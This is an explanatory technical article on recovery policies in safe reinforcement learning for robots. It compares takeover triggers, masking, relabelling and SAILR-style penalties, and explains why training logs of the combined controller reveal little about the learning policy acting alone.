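# Monitoring out-of-region behaviour in reinforcement learning with recovery policies

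## How a recovery policy protects a learning agent

A recovery policy is a backup controller for a machine that learns by trial and error. While the machine practises a task, the learning controller chooses its movements. When the machine strays too far from a posture or position that its designers consider safe, the recovery policy takes over, steers it back and returns control. Roboticists use this arrangement to keep a learning robot from breaking itself. The drawback is that the training data record what the two controllers did together, so they reveal much less about what the learning controller would do on its own.

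### A robot learning to walk

This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. A program tries movements, a scoring rule grades the results, and a training algorithm shifts the program towards movements that scored well. For example, in *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to walk and follow speed commands.

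The *state* is the robot's situation at one instant. For the Go1 it is a list of 49 numbers, including the body's height and tilt, its speed, the joint angles and the commanded walking speed. The *action* is the controller's next order. The Go1's controller sets a target angle for each of 12 joints a hundred times a second. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. The Go1's policy is a small neural network with some randomness in its output, so the robot keeps trying slight variations. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. It gets up to 4 points for moving at the commanded speed, up to 2 for turning at the commanded rate and 1 for staying up, plus a smaller term for lifting the feet and deductions for such things as heavy torque and a tilted body. The usual notation, as in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Bista (2026), is s for the state,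 a for the action, r for the reward and π for the policy.

An *episode* is one attempt. The Go1's episodes last at most 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, and a fall ends them early. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, and the aim of training is to raise it. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The discounted return is therefore r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With the Go1's γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives one second from now counts for 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Published scores are often undiscounted sums. After a fall, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, which pushes the policy towards staying upright.

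*On-policy* methods update a policy using only steps that the policy itself has just taken, while *off-policy* methods can also use steps from an older version of the policy or from a different controller. Daneshmand and colleagues use an on-policy method, which complicates training when a second controller takes over the robot.

### Why trial and error breaks robots

A new policy is bad at its task and improves only by acting and experiencing the consequences. Without a recovery policy, the simulated Go1 fell an average of 17,458 times in a training run of 16 million steps, which is about 44 hours of robot time, or a fall every nine seconds. A simulated robot only needs a reset after a fall, but a fall can break a real robot's leg. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes training a small quadruped called Minitaur in the real world, warns that falls quickly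 damage the hardware.

Failures can interrupt learning as well as break things. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, it learns nothing until somebody wipes up the milk and puts the carton back. For humanoid robots, according to *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), balance controllers can reduce unexpected falls but never eliminate them, and a half-trained policy balances worse than a finished one.

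A recovery policy has an easier job than a walking policy because it only has to keep the robot up and return it to a normal stance. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs separately, in simulation, after removing the rewards for walking. They started its episodes from random heights, tilts and joint angles so that it could practise recovering from awkward positions, then froze it. During the walking training, it takes control well before the robot falls. Most would-be falls therefore become *takeovers*, short periods under the recovery policy's control after which the episode continues.

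With this protection and their own training method, average falls on the Go1 dropped from 17,458 to 830 per run. The recovery policy accounts for only part of this drop, since two other training methods that used the same recovery policy on the same robot averaged 1,753 and 5,410 falls. None of these counts includes falls from training the recovery policy itself. Evidence from hardware is more limited but also suggests that a recovery policy reduces falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time while training a real quadruped with a recovery policy.

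### One episode, step by step

Call the policy in training the *main policy*. Its designers first have to decide where it may act, and that set of states is the *safe region*. For the Go1, Daneshmand and colleagues measure how far the robot is from standing level at a height of 0.3 metres:

distance = √((height − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

Height is in metres; roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt) are in radians. The robot is inside the safe region while this distance is at most the *trigger radius*. With a radius of 0.15, a value from their Go1 settings, a robot at normal height can tilt up to about 8.6 degrees without leaving the region.

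The robot starts upright with the main policy in control and trots forward for 2.4 seconds. Then a foot lands badly, and the body dips to 0.27 metres and rolls 0.14 radians. The distance is 0.143, so the robot is still inside the region and the main policy still chooses the action. One step (0.01 seconds) later, the roll reaches 0.15 radians and the distance 0.153. This is the *first exit* of the episode. The main policy's choices now stop reaching the motors, and the recovery policy reads the same state and sets joint targets that level the body.

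The recovery policy usually brings the distance back below 0.15, and the main policy then resumes from wherever the recovery policy left the robot. The average takeover on the Go1 lasted roughly 20 steps, or a fifth of a second. If recovery fails, the robot falls and the episode ends. This happened in at most about 3% of takeovers on the Go1 and in 8.7% on Ant, a simulated four-legged body with a weaker recovery policy. One episode can contain many takeovers. Some designs hand control back more cautiously. In the quadruped study by Yang and colleagues, the recovery policy keeps control until a forecast shows that the main policy would not immediately trigger it again.

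During training, the robot therefore follows the main policy inside the safe region and the recovery policy outside it. The *mixed policy* is the name for the resulting behaviour, not a third controller designed separately. Terms vary between papers; Thananjeyan and colleagues, for instance, call the main policy the task policy and the combination the composite policy.

### Out of region, out of distribution, unsafe

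A takeover by the recovery policy is often not a near miss, because leaving the safe region is only loosely connected to danger.

A designer defines the safe region with a formula, so a computer can check at every step whether the agent is outside it. The region may be too small to contain the agent's ordinary behaviour. The Go1's gait, for example, does not fit inside the region that Daneshmand and colleagues chose, so the recovery policy was still in control for about 5% of steps at the end of training.

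A state is *out of distribution* for a model if it is unlike the data that model trained on. The same state can be familiar to the main policy and new to the recovery policy, or the reverse. On Ant, for example, the recovery policy began all its training episodes face-up, but a main policy that is still learning can hand over control with the body face-down.

A state is *unsafe* if harm is happening or no available controller can still prevent it. A robot that has toppled too far is unsafe before it hits the floor. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for this situation, which predicts that a humanoid robot is going to fall and then tries to limit the damage. Whether a state is unsafe depends on which controllers are available. A tilt that the recovery policy corrects easily might lead to a certain fall under the main policy alone.

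With the Go1's published definitions and a trigger radius of 0.15, it is easy to construct states that fit one description and not another.

| State of the robot | Outside the safe region? | Out of distribution for the main policy? | Unsafe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-stride at normal height, rolled 10 degrees | Yes, distance 0.17 | No, if its gait often passes through this pose | No |
| Standing level, with a command to walk at 1 metre per second | No, distance 0 | Yes, training commands stop at 0.5 in each direction | Not yet |
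| Body level but sunk to 0.21 metres | No, distance 0.09 | No, if earlier falls looked like this | Yes, it counts as a fall |
| Level at normal height after a hard shove, rolling too fast to stop | No, distance 0 | Yes, if training had no shoves | Yes, the fall is on its way |

Daneshmand and colleagues count the Go1 as fallen when its height drops to 0.22 metres or below or rises to 0.65 metres or above, or when its roll or pitch passes 60 degrees. A level robot that has sunk to 0.21 metres has fallen by that test, yet at this radius it has never left the safe region, so nothing has triggered the recovery policy. Yang and colleagues avoid this gap by including every failure state in the set that triggers the recovery policy. That would not help the shoved robot, because the Go1's distance formula includes height and tilt but no speeds.

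*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies the ideal case, in which a *safety filter* checks each proposed action and overrides the unsafe ones, guaranteeing that the agent never leaves a safe set. The recovery policies of the Go1 and Ant do not guarantee this.

### Whose behaviour is in the data

The robot that left the safe region after 2.4 seconds might not have fallen without the takeover. Trotting robots wobble all the time, and its next footstep might have restored its balance. The training data can't show whether it would have, because the recovery policy took over before the main policy could take that step. The steps after the main policy resumed aren't a clean sample of its behaviour either, because it started from a pose that the recovery policy had produced and that it might never have reached by itself.

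The central problem in monitoring such training is that the mixed policy generates the data, while the goal is often to evaluate the main policy. Daneshmand and colleagues note that, in their method, the return of the main policy alone cannot be observed directly during training because every training episode comes from the mixed policy.

How much this matters depends on whether the recovery policy stays on permanently after training. If it does, the mixed policy is what will run, so its record is the relevant one. Daneshmand and colleagues plan to keep the recovery policy on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes this a principle. Each policy is deployed with the same safety filter it was trained with, because it has learned to work with that filter.

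An agent that does well in training under protection can do much worse once the protection is removed. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal on a flat map without hitting obstacles, and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with a safety filter succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, which was worse than the 51.4% achieved by a policy trained without protection. This dependence can be avoided. A policy trained with the filter and also penalised for needing it succeeded in 92.7% of layouts with the filter off.

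A filter that corrects single actions on a flat map differs greatly from a recovery policy that takes control of a walking robot. The Go1's loss was also smaller, with an average return of 5,384 when the recovery policy was available and 4,800 when it was not. Still, the 38.7% result could not have been inferred from the 98.8% result alone.

The main policy's own behaviour still matters when a recovery policy is permanently in place, because recovery policies fail. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when accidents happened under their method. Those accidents were failed rescues, so a quicker trigger might have helped, but a missing trigger was not the cause. Even a very good controller leaves some risk. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) describes a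 controller that gets a real quadruped back on its feet after a fall, which succeeded in more than 97% of over 100 tests. If takeovers failed 3% of the time, a main policy that needed a hundred of them could expect about three failures, and one that needed ten could expect fewer than one.

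## How takeovers are triggered and how the main policy learns from them

Two design choices largely determine what can be learned about a main policy from its training data. The trigger determines which of the policy's actions reach the motors, and the learning rule determines how the training algorithm handles the steps that the recovery policy controlled. The Go1's trigger, a limit on the distance from a level stance, is one of the simplest. Other systems estimate the risk of the next action or predict whether a recovery would still succeed after it.

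In the formulas below, a is the action that the main policy π proposes in state s, and μ is the recovery policy.

### Distance from a normal stance

A distance trigger has the form

takeover if D(s) > d

where D(s) is the distance from the nominal state and d is the trigger radius. Daneshmand and colleagues wrote a separate distance formula for each robot, and small choices in the formula matter. On Ant, the formula shrinks tilt so heavily that height counts for almost everything. An Ant turned upside down at its normal height of 0.75 metres would be only about 0.03 from nominal, while the radius grows to about 0.4 during training. Ant's distance trigger is in effect a height trigger.

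The radius grows by the same amount at every update, which gives the main policy more room as training goes on but can eventually disable the trigger. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, counts as fallen once its height is more than 0.5 metres from normal or its pitch passes 1.57 radians, a quarter turn. If the pitch limit applies in both directions, a HalfCheetah that has not fallen can be at most √(0.5² + 1.57²) = 1.65 from nominal. Its radius grows to about 2.0 and passes 1.65 roughly four-fifths of the way through training. From then on, the robot would fall before the trigger could fire, so a decline in takeovers late in such a run does not prove that the main policy has improved.

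### Risk of the proposed action

Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, needs no distance formula. It uses a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the probability of a future safety violation:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c is 1 at a step that violates the safety rule and 0 at every other step. The discount factor γ in this sum is separate from the one for rewards. A violation ends the episode, so at most one of the terms is non-zero, and with γ close to 1 the sum is close to the probability that a violation ever happens. The trigger is

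takeover if Q(s, a) > ε

for a chosen risk limit ε.

The critic learns to make its risk estimate for the current step equal c + (1 − c)γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The risk is therefore 1 if a violation has already occurred, and otherwise the discounted risk one step later. The critic needs examples of violations before it can estimate risk, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first train it on stored ones. For navigation tasks, they collected these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot lifts one block without toppling its neighbours, they added noise to the controls near the blocks. They supplied 20,000 stored steps for the block task, though 1,000 turned out to be enough.

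The critic is trained on data from the mixed policy, so Q(s, a) estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a now and then continues with the recovery policy available to take over, not if the main policy acts alone. A low value can mean that the action is harmless, or that it is reckless but the recovery policy usually prevents a violation.

### Comparison with the recovery policy

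A fixed risk limit behaves oddly where nothing can help. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proposed a method called SAILR that compares the proposed action with what the recovery policy would do in the same state:

takeover if Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

Q(s, a) is now the risk of taking action a and then following the recovery policy, and Q(s, μ) is the risk of following the recovery policy from the start. Their difference is the *advantage*, which here means the extra risk of letting the main policy act for one step. The threshold η is the most extra risk the designer will accept.

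SAILR and a plain risk limit can make opposite decisions. The following two examples use a risk limit of ε = 0.2 and an advantage threshold of η = 0.05, and assume for simplicity that both rules use the same estimates. In the first, a robot is sliding towards a wall and will hit it with probability 0.95 whichever controller is in charge. The risk limit triggers a takeover that doesn't reduce the risk, while SAILR leaves the main policy in control because the advantage is zero. In the second, the robot is in open space, where its proposed action carries a risk of 0.15 and the recovery policy's action a risk of 0.01. The risk limit allows the proposed action, but SAILR overrides it because the advantage is 0.14.

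Wagener and colleagues see the first case as an advantage, because the learner can still explore where the recovery policy has become useless. It also means that when there are no takeovers in a SAILR training record, the main policy may be behaving safely, or it may already be in a state from which the recovery policy could do no better.

### Forecasts of a rescue

Some triggers ask whether the recovery policy could still save the system after one more step of the main policy. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, start from a recovery policy that is a simple linear controller and from an *invariant set*, a set of states around a resting point in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the following sequence works: the main policy acts for one step, the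 recovery policy acts for the remaining steps up to a horizon N, no state on the way breaks a safety constraint, and the system reaches the invariant set. Disturbances and sensor noise make the outcome uncertain, so the trigger uses a probability:

takeover if P(the sequence works) < 1 − ε

The method learns the system's dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to every prediction. For each future step, the model gives an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with high probability. The main policy may act only if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safety constraints and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Because the recovery policy is linear, the algorithm can calculate the ellipsoids directly instead of simulating thousands of random futures.

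The recovery policy's quality limits how often this check can succeed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovery policy took over at every step. The robot stayed up and collected the full reward for doing so, but the main policy never controlled it during the run.

The same two researchers, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a related test on individual actions:

takeover if P(a violation ever happens, after action a and then μ) ≥ εₜ

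The per-step limits εₜ must add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts. For example, a total risk of 5% spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli note that this even split is usually too cautious and also describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step. RECREG can compute the probability from known dynamics, from dynamics estimated by counting observed transitions, or from a directly learned critic.

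The formula uses μ because, Goodall and Belardinelli argue, Recovery RL's critic can reject actions that the recovery policy could have handled. That critic measures the risk of the mixed policy, which includes later mistakes by the main policy. RECREG trains its recovery policy to minimise the probability of a violation. As that policy improves, the set of allowed actions grows, even if the main policy stays the same.

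RECREG also handles safety rules about sequences of events. In the video game Seaquest, one such rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG's tabular version adds a small memory to the state to track how close the agent is to breaking the rule. Two identical screens can then differ in safety because the submarine picked up its diver at different times.

### State-triggered and action-triggered rules

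The distance rule is *state-triggered*, since the state alone determines whether the recovery policy takes over. The learned-risk, advantage and RECREG rules are *action-triggered*, since they may accept one proposed action and reject another in the same state.

| Trigger | Takeover condition | Does the proposed action matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | D(s) > d | No |
| Learned risk | Q(s, a) > ε | Yes |
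| Advantage over the recovery policy | Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η | Yes |
| Forecast with Gaussian processes | P(one step of π, then μ, reaches the invariant set safely) < 1 − ε | Yes, in the first step of the forecast |
| Violation probability under the recovery policy | P(violation after a, then μ) ≥ εₜ | Yes |

The Gaussian-process trigger is an awkward case because the first step of its forecast uses the main policy's action. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the switching rule as depending only on the state and the model's safety check. At any one moment, the main policy is a fixed function from states to actions, so the recoverable states form a region. Each training update can change that region by changing the first action. A state can therefore move from outside the region to inside it even though the robot, the model and the recovery policy have not changed.

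The type of trigger affects what a takeover can tell us. A distance-triggered takeover shows only that the robot reached a certain state, whereas an action-triggered one shows that the main policy proposed an action that the rule classed as too dangerous. In Recovery RL, the main policy keeps proposing an action at every step of the takeover, and control returns as soon as a proposal passes the test. The record therefore contains a series of rejected actions but not their consequences. After the first rejection, each proposal also responds to a state that the recovery policy helped to create.

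For action-triggered rules, the "safe region" is, strictly speaking, a set of state-action pairs. Saying that the main policy "left the region" then means that it proposed a rejected action, which can happen without the agent moving.

### Relabelling the recovery action

Suppose the main policy proposes swinging a robot arm left into an obstacle, and the recovery policy lifts the arm instead. If the training algorithm records what actually happened, it stores the state, the lift, the reward and the next state. The main policy can learn from this record what lifting does, but nothing about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing to swing left.

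Thananjeyan and colleagues use *relabelling*, which replaces the executed action in the main policy's training data with the action it proposed. Each record then contains the state, the proposed action (such as "swing left"), the reward and the next state. The recovery policy and the safety critic train on the executed actions because they need to learn those actions' real effects. Without relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the block-lifting task.

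The relabelled data describe an altered world, in which the recovery policy is part of the physics:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the rule accepts a, and P(s′ | s, μ) if it rejects a

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. In the altered world, a rejected action has the same effect as the recovery policy's action. The main policy therefore learns, correctly, that proposing to swing left raises the arm, but not that swinging left would hit the obstacle. If the raised position is good for the task, training can even reinforce the dangerous proposal.

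In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli criticise relabelling on similar grounds. If the trigger wrongly lets some dangerous actions through early in training, the main policy may learn that they pay well, and in their view relabelling does not cure the habit. RECREG's tabular version, which stores a value for every combination of state and action, instead gives every rejected action a value of zero:

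value of a = expected reward + γ × best value in the next state, if the rule accepts a; 0 if it rejects a

The method also updates the value of the action that the recovery policy actually executed. The convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so a rejected action, which gets a value of zero, cannot look better than an accepted one. With negative rewards, the main policy might prefer the rejected action. Even when the assumption holds, an action slightly over the risk limit and an action that guarantees a crash both get a value of zero, so the main policy learns which actions exceed the limit but not by how much.

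### Ending the lesson at the first override

SAILR makes an override a disaster from the learner's point of view. Wagener and colleagues train the main policy on an altered problem in which a rejected action leads to an *absorbing state*, a state that the agent can never leave:

reward = −1 for a rejected action, 0 in the absorbing state, and the ordinary reward r(s, a) otherwise

The real robot continues under the recovery policy, but the main policy's training episode ends at the first override. The episode's record contains the states and actions up to that point, followed by the rejected proposal with its reward of −1. The algorithm may use later steps to improve its risk estimates, but the main policy does not train on them.

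In SAILR, overrides deter the main policy mainly through the loss of future rewards, which outweighs the −1 penalty. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 0.5 per step with γ = 0.99 has an expected discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, and one rejected proposal replaces that 50 with −1. A real accident is penalised slightly less, because an unsafe state gives a reward of 0 from then on. The main policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid all overrides, including unnecessary ones.

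This only works if every state leaves the main policy at least one acceptable action. Otherwise the best plan might be to collect a lot of reward on the way to a state where an override is certain, then accept the penalty. The advantage rule avoids this problem when η is at least zero. In any state, the action with the lowest estimated risk is no riskier than the recovery policy's own choice, so its advantage is at most zero and the rule allows it. A cruder trigger can fail to meet the condition. Wagener and colleagues tried a simple height rule on a half-cheetah. The rule prevented every violation in training, but the resulting main policy was consistently unsafe by itself. They suspect that the rule left some states with no acceptable action.

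When the condition holds, a main policy that nearly solves the altered problem is provably nearly as safe as the recovery policy once the overrides stop. It does this by avoiding rejected actions. It gets no practice at recovering after one, because its training experience always ends at the rejected action.

### Practising in a learned model

The Gaussian-process method of Goodall and Belardinelli keeps real takeovers out of the main policy's training in a different way. The real system runs with its recovery policy and stores every transition, and the Gaussian processes learn the dynamics from these transitions. The main policy then trains inside the learned model, starting from stored states and acting for a short time without a recovery policy. If a simulated run breaks a safety constraint, the algorithm sets all later rewards to zero and stops the run.

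Simulated rollouts end at the first unsafe state, not at the first state that would have triggered a takeover. The main policy can therefore cross the boundary in simulation and learn from the results of its own actions there, which neither SAILR nor Recovery RL allows. However, the recovery policy is almost always in control beyond the boundary in the real system, so the model's training data for those states mostly contains the recovery policy's actions. The model must extrapolate to predict the effects of the main policy's actions there. These predictions may be accurate if the dynamics are smooth, but the real takeovers do not test them.

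### Masking the recovery steps

SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, trains on complete real episodes, including takeovers. It calculates a *policy gradient*, which is how the expected return would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly, and then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the return.

The ordinary gradient calculation assumes that the policy chose every action in the episode. It would credit or penalize the main policy for the recovery policy's choices if it were applied to the actual record of a takeover. SafeExplorer *masks* those steps, leaving their actions out of the gradient. A short derivation shows why this is correct for a distance trigger.

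Write θ for the main policy's parameters and τ for a complete episode, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. The probability of the episode is the product of the probabilities of everything that happened in it:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) [steps inside the region] × ∏ μ(aₜ | sₜ) [steps outside] × ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) [all steps]

The symbol ∏ means "multiply over these steps". The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the last group describes the robot's physics. Neither depends on θ. The recovery policy's factors don't either, because its designers froze it before the main policy's training began. Only the main policy's factors inside the region depend on θ.

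The expected return of the mixed policy is the sum over all possible episodes of p(τ)G(τ), where G(τ) is the return of episode τ. To find its gradient, differentiate p(τ). The factors without θ behave like constants. For the others, the product rule together with the identity ∇π = π∇log π gives

∇p(τ) = p(τ) × ∑ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) [steps inside the region]

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ and ∑ means "add over these steps". Multiplying by G(τ) and summing over all episodes gives the masked gradient:

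∇J_mix = the average over episodes of { ∑ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) [steps inside the region] × G(τ) }

J_mix is the mixed-policy return. The recovery policy no longer appears in the sum, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the probability of the recovery policy's actions. This helps because the recovery policies in these experiments are deterministic and have no probability density to evaluate.

For an episode of 1,000 steps with one takeover of 20 steps, the sum has 980 terms, but the return G(τ) still covers the entire episode. If the takeover ends in a fall, the low return counts against the main policy's actions before the takeover, including the stumble that caused it. The main policy can therefore learn that certain ways of leaving the region end badly, but it learns nothing from the gradient about how to act once it is outside.

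SafeExplorer also attaches a price to successful takeovers. Its training signal sets the reward to zero while the recovery policy is in control, and the value of a state that triggers a takeover of k steps becomes

γᵏ × (value of the state in which the main policy resumes)

This is exact if the physics and the recovery policy are deterministic. With γ = 0.99, an average Go1 takeover of 20 steps multiplies the value by 0.82, and an average Ant takeover of 159 steps multiplies it by 0.20. The main policy therefore has a much stronger incentive to avoid long takeovers than short ones. A failed takeover adds at most a small reward or penalty on its last step, so a fall lowers the value almost entirely through the loss of later reward.

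The word "unbiased" in the title of the SafeExplorer paper describes the masked formula. The full algorithm adds the usual approximations of on-policy training and divides by a varying number of main-policy steps. More importantly for monitoring, the formula gives the gradient of the *mixed-policy* return, which the main and recovery policies earn together. Masking gives the main policy the right share of credit for that return, but it does not make training optimize for how well the main policy would do alone.

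### Why masking fails for action-triggered rules

The derivation needs the main policy's parameters to be absent from everything that happens at a masked step. An action-triggered rule breaks this requirement, because the main policy's own proposals determine how often the recovery policy acts. Under SAILR, for example, the probability that the robot executes action a in state s is

π(a | s) [if the rule accepts a] + w(s) × μ(a | s)

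where w(s) is the probability that the main policy proposes an action that the rule rejects. The recovery policy μ is still fixed, but w(s) changes with θ. Masking the overridden steps throws this dependence away.

An example with a single decision shows the error. Suppose the main policy proposes a lunge with probability p and a step with probability 1 − p. The rule accepts the step, which leads to a return of 5. It always rejects the lunge, and the recovery policy's replacement leads to a return of 4. The expected return is 5(1 − p) + 4p = 5 − p, so its true slope with respect to p is −1. A masked calculation keeps only the accepted step's term, 5(1 − p), and gives a slope of −5, which has the right sign but is five times too large. If the replacement led to a return of 6 instead, the true slope would be +1 and the masked calculation would still give −5, so training would lower p when it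 should raise it.

Relabelling fixes this example. If the algorithm keeps the overridden step and records it as a lunge with a return of 4, the two contributions are −5 and +4, which add up to the correct −1. This works because the proposed action determines what happens next in Recovery RL's altered world. As long as the trigger and the recovery policy stay fixed during an update, the main policy chooses every action in that world and the ordinary gradient is valid.

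With a distance trigger, by contrast, the main policy's proposal has no effect once the robot is outside the region. Daneshmand and colleagues say that relabelling biases on-policy methods in this setting. That seems too harsh for the basic gradient formula. If the proposals are fresh samples from the main policy, their contributions average out to zero and only add noise. The noise can still slow learning, and masking removes it. The safest conclusion is that the learning rule has to match the trigger. Simple masking would also fail with the Gaussian-process trigger, because its region moves when θ changes, but Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem by training the main policy in simulation.

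### Copying successful takeovers

Masking leaves a gap in the main policy's education. It gives the policy reasons to stay inside the region but no example of what to do outside. SafeExplorer fills part of the gap by imitation. For each step of a takeover that brought the robot back into the region, the algorithm nudges the main policy towards the recovery policy's action. The added term in the training loss is

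−(λ/n) × ∑ σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) [steps outside the region]

where aₜ is the recovery policy's action, n is the number of recovery-controlled steps in the batch and λ is a small weight, 0.001 in the main experiments. The *outcome gate* σ is 1 for every step of a successful takeover and 0 for every step of a failed one. If the batch of data ends in the middle of a takeover, the algorithm provisionally treats the takeover as a success.

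Without the gate, this would be ordinary imitation learning, and the main policy would copy actions that preceded falls as readily as those that prevented them. The gate matters most on Ant, where the recovery policy fails most often. But it accepts or rejects each takeover as a whole, so it keeps clumsy movements when the robot recovered anyway and discards sensible ones when the robot could no longer recover.

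The imitation term is separate from the masked gradient and deliberately pulls the main policy away from pure maximisation of the return. It teaches the main policy which actions worked for the recovery policy in states outside the region, which neither relabelling nor SAILR's penalty can do. Training does not test whether those actions would also work for the main policy, because the distance trigger takes control away from it in those states. There are also fewer examples from the states where they would be most useful. If the recovery policy always fails from a state, that state contributes none, so the main policy's behaviour there depends on how its neural network generalises from easier cases.

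## What the training log can and cannot record

A robot's training log can record every state the robot visits, every action that reaches its motors and every reward. This record describes the mixed policy completely but the main policy only in part, because it omits how the main policy would have behaved if the recovery policy had not taken over. Longer training does not solve this, since the same information is missing for every new takeover.

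### Two rates and two returns

Daneshmand and colleagues define two pairs of quantities, each with one member that training reveals and one that it hides. The first pair measures time spent outside the safe region. Count the steps of an episode from t = 0 and give step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. These weights add up to 1 and shrink by the factor γ at every step, as the weights on rewards do. Then

α = ∑ (1 − γ)γᵗ × P(sₜ is outside the region when the mixed policy runs)

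β = ∑ (1 − γ)γᵗ × P(sₜ is outside the region when the main policy runs alone)

α is the *recovery rate* and β is the *out-of-region rate*. Both use the same starting states, physics, region and weights. They differ only in which policy generates the states. "Alone" means the same network as at that moment of training, with no recovery policy and no further learning.

The second pair consists of the two returns:

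J_mix = the average of ∑ γᵗrₜ over episodes of the mixed policy

J = the average of ∑ γᵗrₜ over episodes of the main policy alone

J_mix is the *mixed-policy return* and J is the *main-policy return*. Training produces only mixed-policy episodes, so it can be used to estimate α and J_mix but not β or J. Measuring β and J directly requires a separate test with the recovery policy switched off.

All four numbers depend on the main policy's current parameters and trigger radius. Both change during training, with the Go1's radius growing from 0.05 to about 0.2, so a rate averaged over a whole run mixes many policies and regions. The recovery policy controlled about 12.9% of the Go1's steps over the whole run, compared with about 5% at the end.

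Researchers who let people correct a robot use a rate much like α. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports a human intervention rate, which counts the steps that a person controls. Automated controllers also help its robots, and the paper reports each controller's share of the time separately. Without that breakdown, a falling human rate could mean that automated help had replaced the person.

### What a log can hold

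| Quantity | Can the training log contain it? | Source of the information, or what is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery rate, α | Yes | A flag on every step that the recovery policy controls |
| Number and length of takeovers | Yes | Unbroken runs of flagged steps |
| Time and state of the first exit | Yes | The first flagged step of the episode |
| Outcome of each takeover | Yes | Return to the region, a fall, or no outcome yet when the data end |
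| Falls and return under the mixed policy | Yes | Episode endings and the original task rewards |
| Action the main policy would propose during a takeover | Yes, if the software computes it | One extra evaluation of the policy at the logged state |
| Consequences of that proposed action | No | The recovery policy's action produced the next state |
| Out-of-region rate, β | No | The states the main policy would have reached after an exit |
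| Falls and return without the recovery policy | No | Complete episodes of the main policy alone |
| Whether a takeover was needed | No | The outcome from the same moment without a takeover |

A "yes" in the table means that a log can contain the quantity, but real logs are often incomplete. For example, SafeExplorer sets the reward to zero during takeovers, so adding up the stored rewards would give the wrong mixed-policy return. Daneshmand and colleagues calculate their published returns from the original rewards instead. Their detailed Go1 logs cover only the first 6.2 million of 16 million steps, so the 12.9% figure is an estimate.

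Their logs also give the average length of takeovers but not the distribution of lengths. An average of 20 steps could describe takeovers that all last about 20 steps, or many two-step corrections and a few takeovers lasting hundreds of steps, which would be more worrying.

### Proposals without consequences

The main policy can propose an action in any state, and action-triggered systems such as Recovery RL already compute its proposals during takeovers. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for training physical robots, the recovery policy returns control once the main policy's proposals fall within limits on estimated risk and on the safety critic's uncertainty.

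A distance trigger does not use the main policy's proposed actions, and SafeExplorer does not store them during takeovers. It stores the recovery policy's action and the probability density that the main policy assigned to that action. Developers could reconstruct the proposals later, but only with the parameters the main policy had when it made them. The Go1's policy goes through about 1,950 rounds of updates in a run, so saving each proposal when it is made is much easier.

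A stored proposal shows how far the two controllers' actions differ, but not which action is right. Anyone who reads relabelled data, such as those of Thananjeyan and colleagues, as a history of the robot will wrongly attribute the consequences of the recovery policy's actions to the proposed actions.

A predictive model can estimate what would have happened if a replaced command had been executed. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) studied controllers for heating simulated buildings, with two protective layers that can change each command. The evaluation logs both the proposed and the executed command, and a model predicts how far each would push the temperature outside the comfort range one step (15 minutes) later. For a simple rule-based controller, the average predicted violation was 0.736 for the proposed commands and 0.302 for the executed ones, so the protective layers appear to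 have prevented much of the violation.

For a small learned controller in the same study, the order was reversed, with 0.048 for the proposed commands and 0.316 for the executed ones. Either the protective layers made comfort worse, or the model predicted too little discomfort for commands that never reached the heating system. A log of executed commands is not enough to tell which. The model also predicts only one step ahead from states that the protected system reached, so even a perfect model would not show how a whole day would go without protection.

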